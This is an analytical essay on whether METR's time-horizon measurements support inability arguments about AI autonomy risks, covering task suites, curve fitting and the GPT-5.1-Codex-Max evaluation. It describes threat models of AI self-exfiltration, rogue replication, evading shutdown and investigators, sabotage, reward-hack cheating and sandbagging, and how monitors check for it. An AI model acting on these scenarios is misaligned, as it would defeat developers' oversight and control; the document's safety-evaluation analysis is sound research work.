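# Whether software-task time horizons measure the capabilities behind autonomy threat models

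## What does a time horizon measure, and what would make it valid evidence?

In November 2025 METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, assessed OpenAI's model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR projected that even the models OpenAI might build in the following six months would fail more often than not at software tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. Based on this projection and its experience of how agents perform outside of tests, METR concluded that those models were unlikely to automate AI research or to gain and defend the resources they would need to run independently of humans.

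That projection is based on time horizons. An AI agent's time horizon is how long humans take to complete the tasks at which it should succeed at a stated rate, 50 percent by default. A model with a two-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time at test tasks that take a skilled person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The chart of that trend soon appeared in newspapers and in political arguments over whether to slow AI development. Time horizons can also inform the choice of safeguards, which many AI developers have committed to basing on tests of what their models can do.

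In this field, an agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps. The software that supplies the tools and manages the loop is called the scaffold. A time horizon measures the model and scaffold together, and changing the scaffold can change the result considerably. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's own scaffold, but METR's preliminary estimate with OpenAI's Codex scaffold, on a slightly different set of tasks, was below an hour.

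### The tasks and the human times

METR takes its tasks from three collections. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning, with tasks that take people one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench has a few hard problems in machine-learning research engineering, each rated at eight hours. SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) has 66 single steps of a programmer's work that take one to 30 seconds each. METR added it mainly so that models from before 2023 would score above zero.

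The task at the bottom of the range is to say which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to speed up a tool for simulating financial trades, aiming for a thirtyfold gain, by writing custom GPU code without breaking any of the tool's functions. All of these tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results.

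METR measured how long the tasks take by paying professionals to do them and timing the work. The original study, by Kwa and colleagues, used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by people with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow worker distorts less than an ordinary average. METR uses estimates for tasks without usable timings, most often the longest ones. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January, as Time Horizon 1.1, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

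The agent then attempts every task several times, usually six or eight, within a limit on how much text it may process. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at a human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for cheating, where the agent exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, and mark those attempts as failures.

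### The curve

All this yields a success rate for each agent on each task, and a length for each task. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer, and METR summarises the decline with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\log_2 h \,-\, \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the agent's 50 percent time horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Because task length enters as a logarithm, every doubling of length cuts the odds of success by the same proportion. METR fits *h* and *β* to each agent's record. The method is adapted from item response theory, the branch of statistics used in many school and aptitude tests. Test designers ordinarily infer a question's difficulty from who gets it right, whereas METR bases a task's difficulty on how long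 it takes humans.

METR published two points on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's success curve, 50 percent at 162 minutes and 80 percent at about 30 minutes, so we can calculate its slope. A success rate of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, or log-odds of ln 4 = 1.39, and 50 percent means log-odds of 0. Going from 30 minutes to 162 takes 2.43 doublings, so the log-odds fall by 1.39 / 2.43, or about 0.57, per doubling. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a little over 40 percent. A 20-hour task is 1,200 minutes, or 2.89 doublings above the 50 percent horizon. Its log-odds are −2.89 × 0.57 = −1.65, a success rate of about 16 percent. The same curve gives 69 percent for a one-hour task and 29 percent for an eight-hour one.

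The 16 percent estimate is less precise than it looks. METR's 95 percent interval for the horizon ran from 75 to 350 minutes, and with the slope held fixed, those endpoints give estimates of 9 and 27 percent. The suite also has few tasks near 20 hours and none above 30, so the curve's values for the longest tasks depend heavily on its assumed shape.

With that shape, a better record can produce a lower time horizon. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) changed every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes into a success, and the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Strong agents sometimes fail trivial tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which raises its estimates for long tasks. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. A version with one slope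 shared by all models best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit.

### What the number leaves out

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense is something like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. A long run of small jobs does not count. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its measurements, gives the example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems, which METR would class as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

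An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can take over any eight hours of a professional's day. The people METR times have no prior context for a task, so its two-hour tasks resemble what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project might need much less time. The measure covers only software and closely related work, and one of its main developers, writing for METR nine months after the original study, reported that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude.

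### Readings since GPT-5

The table gives METR's 50 percent horizons for models from August 2025 onwards. Aigazine reported the first figure for Claude Opus 4.6 at its release. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for the corrected figure.

| Model | Task suite | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 2 h 18 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min |
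| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | original | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 15 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first figure | 1.1 | about 14.5 h | 6 h to 98 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 1.1 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 h to 66 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.1 | 11.3 h | 5 h to 40 h |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected its fitting program, which had penalized steep slopes. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the strongest models' horizons. Removing it cut recent 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent. The table's figures for GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 predate the correction. The inputs to the worked example do too, so its 16 percent figure is probably a little high.

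METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its chart on 8 May 2026 and posted a notice the same day that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. In June, METR (2026) did not consider its figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement, because the result depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating.

On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's revised measurement, with new evaluations of public models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did worse on work that required judgement than on coding. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information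 that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This account is third-hand, but if its figure is a 50 percent horizon like the earlier ones, the best public models have passed the 20 hours in METR's 2025 argument.

The trend across models is much more reliable than any single model's measured horizon. A suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's score, so the errors largely cancel in comparisons between models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between workers, however, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor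 of 2.3 in either direction. A claim of inability depends on the level of the horizon, and a factor of two can decide whether a model falls above or below the relevant threshold.

### Construct validity

Even if the time-horizon measurements were exact, they would still measure success at software tasks, and METR used them to draw a conclusion about something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its users take it to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), by the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, is the classic statement of the idea, and it was written with traits in mind for which no single outside criterion is adequate. Testers can't compare an intelligence score with intelligence itself, so they have to say what the trait should lead to, then check whether people with high and low scores differ in those ways. The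 capacity to survive outside human control is a similar case, since an evaluator cannot safely release an AI system among real opponents to see how it fares.

AI benchmarks often do badly by this standard. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found recurring faults in how their makers defined the ability being measured, chose the tasks and scored them.

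One assumption behind time horizons is that tasks that take humans longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures and plotted it against human time, allowing the curve to take any rising shape. Human time was a good guide to difficulty overall, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks at the upper end of that range were hardly harder for AI than tasks at the lower end. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller step in difficulty than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees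 Celsius.

An argument from inability can still work if the units are uneven. It requires only that any system able to cause the harm would score above some threshold, and that evaluators know where that threshold is. The kink Nguyen and Fithian found is also well below the range where the threshold would fall, and they found the relation close to linear above 30 minutes. But their check covers only the tasks in the suite, and it concerns difficulty at these kinds of task. Whether the scores can support a conclusion about autonomous danger depends on four further questions.

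*Does the test sample the right content?* METR's suite contains software problems with clear goals, while the threats also involve things like keeping money and computers when somebody is trying to take them away. More precise scoring would not fix that omission. Even within software, METR has no fixed definition of the tasks the suite is meant to represent, and the choice of tasks changes the results. Enlarging the suite in January raised GPT-5's horizon by 55 percent and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. Leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench tasks at which it excels. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

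Time horizons agree only partly with other measures of the same thing. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source programs, and again found exponential growth, but the doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 143 on their own tasks for models from the same period. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price, which ought to rise with the hours it takes, and a model's success rate. METR's developer could not say why. Even perfect agreement among these benchmarks would be limited evidence, because they are all software tests. The comparison that matters for the threat models is with tests of a different kind, such as asking an agent to obtain computing power or earn money.

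One test of a time horizon's validity is whether it predicts real outcomes, as a college entrance exam should predict students' later grades. For a time horizon, those outcomes would be how much faster AI researchers work with a given model, or how long an agent keeps itself running when people try to stop it. In 2025 METR treated the time horizon as a rough upper bound on real-world capability, based on the general observation that agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks. This is an empirical claim that time horizons err on the high side, and it could be true for office work but false for, say, breaking into computers.

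A test may rank systems perfectly without showing the score at which they become dangerous. Doctors face the same problem in medical screening, and they settle it by following patients on both sides of a proposed threshold and weighing missed cases against false alarms. METR had no such data when it judged that a 20-hour horizon was still too low for catastrophic risk through either threat model. It reasoned from what earlier agents had done in practice and from the kinds of task that agents at that level would still fail, such as rebuilding an old Flash video game or writing a text adventure to a specification. If models now finish a week's work half the time, METR can no longer cite those failures. It would then need either a higher threshold, with reasons for it, or different evidence to claim that models are still too weak to pose catastrophic risk.

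## What do the feared autonomous actions demand that test tasks leave out?

METR's November 2025 conclusion covered automated AI research and rogue replication, which METR regards as precursors to an AI takeover. Rogue replication can involve self-exfiltration and resource acquisition, two narrower actions that are also dangerous on their own. These four threats make very different demands on an agent, and METR's tasks resemble some of the threats much more closely than others.

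### The four threats

*Self-exfiltration* is when an AI system copies its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to computers outside its developer's control. The system has to reach the weights, get them past the developer's security and have somewhere to store them. To run, the copy also needs supporting software, so *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying the weights, application code and runtime environment on other machines without human supervision.

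*Resource acquisition* means getting the money, computing power and accounts that a system needs to keep running. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a proposal for how AI systems could support themselves, defines break-even as the point where expected revenue covers the costs of running the model, storing data and using paid services. Some obstacles are administrative. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as of February 2026 models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers.

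*Rogue replication* means that an AI system acquires, maintains and defends the resources it needs to run independently of humans. METR set out this threat model in November 2024, but the idea goes back to its work in 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) called it autonomous replication and adaptation, meaning that a system could make money, buy computing power, install and improve itself on new machines, and switch strategies when one failed. The definition deliberately did not require the system to escape from its developer, so that the threshold would still be useful if the weights were leaked or stolen.

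Their list had no separate item for surviving opposition. METR's definition now includes evading shutdown, and METR expects an agent hiding from police or fraud-prevention teams to need much greater reliability at much more complex operations. The main worry in both versions is scale. Copies could spend their income on more copies or on training better successors, and even simple crimes such as blackmail could do great harm if enough copies committed them.

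*Automated AI research* means that AI systems do so much of AI development that progress speeds up sharply. METR's threshold in 2025 was a tenfold speed-up of researchers compared with no AI assistance, or any other route to an intelligence explosion. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) shows that AI companies set different thresholds. Anthropic's lower threshold was full automation of an entry-level, remote-only researcher's job. OpenAI's was an effect like giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. One form of OpenAI's upper threshold was a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. Microsoft's "high" level of autonomy included completing generalist tasks worth several days of human labor, which is close to a time horizon.

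Automated AI research poses dangers besides rapid progress. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warns that automation could weaken human oversight of AI development, and that agents inside a company might sabotage safety work or run unauthorized copies on the company's servers.

### Where the tasks came from

METR's first tests of autonomy resembled the threats more than its present suite does. In the 2023 pilot, Kinniment and colleagues gave four agents 12 tasks, including setting up a Bitcoin wallet, installing a language model on a rented server and obtaining a consenting student's password with a deceptive email. Human overseers checked actions that could affect the outside world, intercepted the emails and simulated the student's replies. A person judged whether the agents had completed each task, and they completed only the easiest ones. The researchers were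 fairly confident that any system able to replicate itself in messy real conditions would solve most or all of the 12.

A year later METR was building its tests around general ability. In the notes to a suite it released in 2024, METR acknowledged that the tasks were "not that closely tied to particular threat models" and described them as measuring something like professional-level engineering and research. METR had tried to isolate core abilities, such as reasoning and recovering from errors, from the effects of particular tools or a model's willingness to do the task. This makes results easier to interpret, but it also removes some obstacles that a rogue agent would face. For example, agents in 2023 often failed to create email accounts.

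The enlargement of the time-horizon suite in January 2026 did not reverse this choice. All 73 tasks that METR added came from HCAST.

### Five differences from real work

In an appendix to the original time-horizon study, Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which their tasks differ systematically from real ones.

**Automatic scoring.** In one RE-Bench task, the agent writes GPU code to compute running totals over 100 billion numbers, and its score depends on how fast the code runs. Nobody has to judge whether the problem was worth solving. An AI system in charge of research would constantly have to make such judgements, for instance whether a small gain in a cheap trial justifies an expensive training run.

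The original suite included five tasks in which the agent writes code that has to withstand an adversary, but no task required the agent itself to cooperate or compete with people or other agents. A rogue system would face both kinds of demand. For example, if a cloud company closed one of the system's accounts, investigators could use what they found there to look for its other accounts, and the system would have to anticipate what they would do.

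Few HCAST tasks make the agent economize on scarce resources. In one that does, the agent must work out a hidden function and is penalized for every probe. This was among the hardest tasks of its length for the models in the study. RE-Bench has another, in which the agent must predict the best settings for a training run from experiments less than one-fiftieth the size of that run. Scarcity would affect nearly everything a self-supporting system did, because money lost on a failed venture could no longer pay for its servers.

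**Few mistakes on the test tasks have lasting consequences.** During one debugging task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet put new code in the wrong place, made several faulty repairs and finally rewrote the whole file. Its earlier errors did no lasting damage. An agent trying to copy its weights out of a company's network might set off an alarm with its first error, and the company could then shut it down and fix the weakness. Kwa and colleagues avoided unforgiving tasks partly because timing humans on them is expensive.

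**Static environments.** In one nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix an error in a molecular simulation's input files, which stay the same until the agent edits them. A system that kept copies of itself running for weeks would have to deal with software updates, price changes and closed accounts. Test designers can reproduce some of these changes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test in which an automated process periodically cuts back the services an agent has deployed, though such a process is much easier to plan around than a person investigating the agent.

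These five differences are among 16 features of messy work on which Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. The average task had 3.2 of the features, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and 15. Rogue replication would have at least a dozen by the same definitions. A rogue system would also often be unable to tell whether an account had closed because of its own behavior or for an unrelated reason, a feature they call difficult counterfactuals. It would have to modify itself, coordinate activities in real time and seek out information nobody had given it.

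### Which threats the suite resembles

The table compares what the four threats demand with what the suite contains. The threat entries are judgements based on the definitions above. The last column follows Kwa and colleagues' description of their original suite.

| Feature | Self-exfiltration | Resource acquisition | Rogue replication | Automated AI research | Does the suite sample it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
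| Opponents | Yes: the developer's security staff | Often: fraud checks, competitors | Yes, throughout | Rarely | Barely: five tasks on code that withstands an adversary |
| Irreversible errors | Yes: one alarm may end the attempt | Some | Yes, though losing one copy may not matter | Some, mostly wasted computing | Very rarely |
| Upkeep over weeks | No | Yes, for a steady income | Yes | Yes | No |
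| Success that is hard to check | Partly: the copy may run, but did anyone notice? | Rarely: money arrives or it doesn't | Partly: hidden investigations | Yes | No |
| Need for money or identity | Sometimes, for a destination | Yes | Yes | No: the developer pays | No |
| Coordination | Little | Yes, with customers or helpers | Yes, among copies | Yes, with researchers and other agents | No |

Of the feared actions, self-exfiltration shares the most technical skills with the test suite. HCAST includes cybersecurity exercises in which the agent exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text, and others in which it works out what a compiled program does. Failure at these is some evidence that an agent would struggle to get through a company's defenses, but much weaker evidence about whether it could stay unnoticed, because nobody in the exercises is trying to detect the agent.

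The length of the work also depends on the defenses. An expert might need very little time to copy weights from a poorly protected server, but weeks to copy them from a well-protected one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey, reported that models could already exfiltrate their weights under simple security arrangements. It also put GPT-5's time horizon, a little over two hours, far below the weeks-long tasks it estimated autonomous replication would require. Any threshold for self-exfiltration would therefore have to specify the security the model faces, and a 20-hour threshold chosen with rogue replication in mind could be much too high for a poorly secured developer.

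An agent might acquire resources by working as a freelance programmer. Some of that work would be much like METR's tasks, but the agent would also need to find customers, agree with them on what they wanted and receive payment without a legal identity. The suite has no tasks like these last three. An agent with a long time horizon could therefore still be unable to earn anything, and one with a short time horizon might make money at something other than software.

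The mismatch is largest for rogue replication, particularly for keeping resources. The closest task in METR's 2025 argument is a hypothetical one of more than 20 hours, to set up a language model service that keeps working when hardware fails. An agent that could do this would know how to spread copies over several machines and restart the ones that stop. But investigators, unlike hardware failures, get better at finding the remaining copies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside four AI companies and found that they could plausibly start small unauthorized deployments but could not make them highly robust.

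The suite leaves out less of what automated AI research demands. The seven original RE-Bench tasks are real research engineering, and a developer's own agent would need neither money nor a false identity to do such work. The suite lacks the rest of a research program: choosing the questions, deciding which results to believe, working with others and keeping all of this up for months. These are serious omissions, but longer and more open-ended tasks of the same general kind could in principle reduce them. More software tasks would do little, however, to test whether an agent can keep control of its servers when investigators are looking for it.

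### What a threat may make easier

Every omission discussed so far is a reason to expect agents to do worse at the feared actions than at the test tasks, but some features of the test tasks make those tasks harder than the feared actions.

METR chooses the test tasks, and failing any of them lowers an agent's time horizon. A rogue agent could choose its own target and method, so it could avoid whatever it was bad at. It would need only one source of income that worked, or one gap in a company's security. This freedom matters more for an AI than for a typical human professional, because AI abilities are so uneven. METR notes that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Such an agent would look much more capable if it could pick its tasks from the first group. To do that, it would have to know what it was good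 at, which many agents judge poorly, or find out by trying.

The standard of work can be lower too. Kwa and colleagues gave agents five real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, and the maintainers scored each solution as they would a colleague's. A solution that needed minor changes before acceptance got 0.25 out of 1. A rogue agent doesn't need a maintainer's approval, so its code can be ugly, badly documented and impossible for anyone else to maintain, as long as it works. The agent also doesn't have to match a human expert, which is the pass mark on RE-Bench. By the criterion in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, it has to earn more than it costs to run, which a mediocre agent can do if its costs are low.

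People may also remove obstacles for an AI system. Kinniment and colleagues pointed out that someone who had stolen a model could fine-tune it to bring out its ability to replicate, and that a system with money could pay humans to do things for it. A test of what an agent can do alone would miss both possibilities.

Low standards help less with automated AI research, since a flawed training method does not speed up progress just because nobody reviewed it. But the developer wants the research to succeed and can supply the computing power, write a scaffold for the job, explain the project's history to the agent and assign the parts the agent does badly to human staff.

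## How do evaluators argue from a time horizon to inability?

METR makes an inability argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, concluding that this model and the ones OpenAI might build soon after it are acceptable because they are too weak to do the harm. The time horizon is the evidence of weakness, but connecting it to the threats requires several other premises.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

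*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form of this argument. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. Six industries in Britain present safety evidence this way. The paper describes four grounds for calling an AI system safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe, it is unable to do so given control measures such as monitoring, it could do so but reliably behaves well (which the paper calls trustworthiness), or AI advisers that have earned trust vouch for it. A claim of inability has to hold even if somebody publishes the model's weights and removes every restriction on its use.

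First, a red team, a group of people who think like attackers, lists the ways an unrestricted system or its users could cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe stand-ins chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies. For an AI system that supports itself on the internet and copies itself, one suggested proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online market for small jobs.

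Besides showing that the system fails the proxy tasks, the developer has to train it on human demonstrations of those tasks, show that it still fails, and give reasons to think this training would have brought out any hidden ability. The system must remain incapable for as long as it is in use, even if people write better scaffolds for it. The red team must be about as good at inventing strategies as real attackers, or as the AI system itself.

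Developers can rarely establish all of this, so Clymer and colleagues asked for a margin of safety, meaning the system should be far from having the dangerous capability. Ideally, evaluators would measure capability on a continuous scale and track the margin as it shrinks. Clymer and colleagues rated tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but of little use for very powerful systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive tasks could probably also support and copy itself.

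*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability, because the methods for showing it are relatively well established, and that these arguments would stop working as models crossed danger thresholds. Developers would then have to rely on control or trustworthiness, which did not yet have well-established methods. Evaluators therefore need some advance warning that the inability argument is going to fail.

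### From a replication test to a general scale

The 2023 pilot by Kinniment and colleagues followed this method fairly closely, using 12 tasks as proxies for autonomous replication. But the threshold was described in words, so two evaluators could apply it differently, and a dozen pass-or-fail results give little indication of how close a failing model is to passing.

In *34 - AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024), an episode of the podcast AXRP, METR's founder Beth Barnes said it would be more useful to have a smooth scale of dangerous capability with a line marked on it, so that evaluators could watch models approach the line and extrapolate. The scale would have to reach dangerous levels of capability, and a step near the bottom would have to mean the same as a step near the top. Barnes suggested that the time a task takes a human, or the cost of hiring somebody to do it, might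 provide such a scale. The first time-horizon study came out eight months later.

Barnes also had reasons for testing general autonomy instead of many separate dangers. A model that can gather resources, keep notes and coordinate with its copies is likely to become dangerous before one that can do none of this, so one set of tests gives early warning of several threats. A model that could improve itself, or pay for many attempts to bring out its own abilities, would also undermine every other capability test, because it could put more effort into raising its performance than the evaluators had.

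Realistic tests of replication are hard to run as well. A rogue system might rent servers from criminals, which an evaluator cannot let a model do. Barnes thought the most realistic tests might take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing per attempt. A model might also fail every task for the same trivial reason. When METR tested an early version of GPT-4, a person operated the web browser for the model, because Barnes's team expected developers to fix the browsing problems soon and wanted to see what else would go wrong.

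Barnes told Filan that METR was trying to build a chain from real harm, through the activities that would lead to it, to a long realistic task, and then to shorter and cheaper tasks that evaluators can repeat. Each step can leave something out. Barnes warned, for instance, that a medical exam is a decent guide to how good a doctor a person will be but a much worse guide for an AI. The time horizon greatly improved measurement on the shorter, cheaper tasks, but METR still had to connect those results to the real harm.

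### The argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Laid out in steps, METR's argument of November 2025 runs as follows, with the kind of support for each step in italics.

1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a 50 percent time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 75 to 350 minutes. *Measured.*
2. The model is on the existing trend, and METR has not badly underestimated it. *Partly measured, partly taken on OpenAI's word.*
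3. If the trend holds, the horizon of OpenAI's best model will be at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. *Extrapolated.*
4. Most other ways of extrapolating also stay below 20 hours for the next six months. *Judged, with some confidential information from OpenAI.*
5. Agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks, so 20 hours is also a rough upper bound on their real-world ability. *Judged from experience.*
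6. An agent with a 20-hour horizon is still too weak to speed up AI researchers tenfold, or to acquire resources and defend them. *Judged.*
7. OpenAI's models of the next six months are therefore unlikely to do either. *Conclusion.*

METR also concluded from this that the risk of an AI takeover from those models was very low. It left out sabotage inside AI companies, which it thought might require much closer work with the developer to assess.

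Most of the argument is about models that did not yet exist. Both threats could arise inside OpenAI before it released a model, so assessing only GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have been too late. METR's earlier assessment of GPT-5 covered further improvements no larger than the step from o3 to GPT-5. This was somewhat circular, because it assumed a limit on the improvement that a forecast should predict. METR therefore switched to covering a fixed period of six months.

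To extrapolate, METR used a bootstrap, which resamples a dataset at random many times and repeats the calculation on each sample. Each sample gave a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the previous years. METR projected each horizon forward at the matching growth rate, starting 60 days before the model's release because OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models internally by then. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons.

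A rough calculation shows how cautious this was. Including the 60-day allowance, there were about seven months of growth up to mid-April 2026. Over that time, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes would grow to 5 hours 24 minutes at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, or to about 9 hours at the four-month doubling time of more recent models. METR's figure of 13 hours 25 minutes is about 50% higher than the faster projection, and the 20-hour bound is roughly 50% higher again. Some of that last increase had to cover the final weeks of the six months, which ran into May.

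The forecast depended on the trend continuing. METR could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, and it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

METR also had a little direct evidence from tasks near the bound. It ran the model on two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: the text adventure, and a program that tells people when and where to stargaze. All five attempts at each project failed, though an early version of the model made six of the ten attempts. The curve fitted to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a success rate of about 16 percent at 20 hours. At that rate, ten independent attempts would all fail about one time in six, so the result is consistent with the curve but is only a weak test of it.

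### What OpenAI had to vouch for

To argue that a model is unable to do something, evaluators need to know whether it could do more than it did in a test. Clymer and colleagues propose that evaluators train the model on the proxy tasks to find out. METR instead tried several scaffolds and sent OpenAI a list of questions on 5 November, a day after it first got access to the model. OpenAI answered the most critical ones within five days, and the whole evaluation took two weeks.

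Several of OpenAI's answers were meant to rule out hidden ability. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that those results matched what it expected from the increase in training. If OpenAI had withheld a technique that doubled the model's horizon, the true figure would have been 5 hours 24 minutes, still inside METR's interval. The assurances therefore only had to rule out a large amount of hidden ability.

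Other answers concerned deception, because a model that recognizes a test might fail on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI said it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces, the text a model writes for itself as it works. It also said it did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it handle security-critical functions without some human oversight, so the model had no unexpectedly easy way to tamper with evidence.

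METR did its own check for sandbagging, using a GPT-5-based monitor and human reviewers, and found no sign of it in 81 transcripts with visible reasoning. The monitor had earlier caught 79 percent of artificial examples. METR (2025) had also found evidence that automated monitors detect complex reasoning more reliably than simple reasoning, so elaborate deception should be easier to catch than crude deception. Still, METR called its evidence on sandbagging weak and wrote that it was less confident than it would like to be.

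METR assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true and did not independently verify them. Readers cannot examine the assurance that supports the 20-hour bound. METR chose the 60-day allowance before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject, and then received confidential information that made it more confident. A nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR reported that OpenAI reviewed the text only for confidentiality and that the review changed no conclusions. METR also warned the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

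### From 20 hours to the threats

With no measured threshold for danger, METR had to judge whether 20 hours was low enough, and it gave different reasons for each threat.

To do research ten times faster, people must do the same work in a tenth of the time. METR expected that reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code would take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. A tenfold speed-up would therefore require AI to do nearly all the engineering with hardly any checking. METR thought the agents would be too unreliable for that. It expected their 80 percent horizon to be about a quarter of their 50 percent horizon, so they would fail more than a fifth of day-long test tasks. It also cited its early-2025 trial, in which AI tools gave experienced programmers little or no benefit.

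METR was much less specific about rogue replication. It expected an agent in hiding to need greater reliability, but gave no success rate or task length for this. Its judgement about replication therefore includes no number comparable to the time code reviews take, which somebody could measure to test the judgement about research.

A model can also fail at a task more often than not and still be able to do it. If METR's worst-case model, with a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, had the same slope as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its log-odds of success would fall by 0.57 with each doubling of task length. A 20-hour task is 0.58 doublings above that horizon, so the log-odds would be −0.33, a success rate of 42 percent. A model with a horizon at the 20-hour bound would, by definition, succeed at 20-hour tasks half the time.

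These rates are far too high for the 20-hour tasks to serve as proxy tasks, which Clymer and colleagues define as tasks the system must be unable to do. METR inferred that the model was unable to do something harder, but never placed that on the scale. The same curve gives the worst-case model a 29 percent chance of completing a 40-hour task and about a 12 percent chance of completing a 160-hour one, roughly a month's work, although the suite has no tasks that long.

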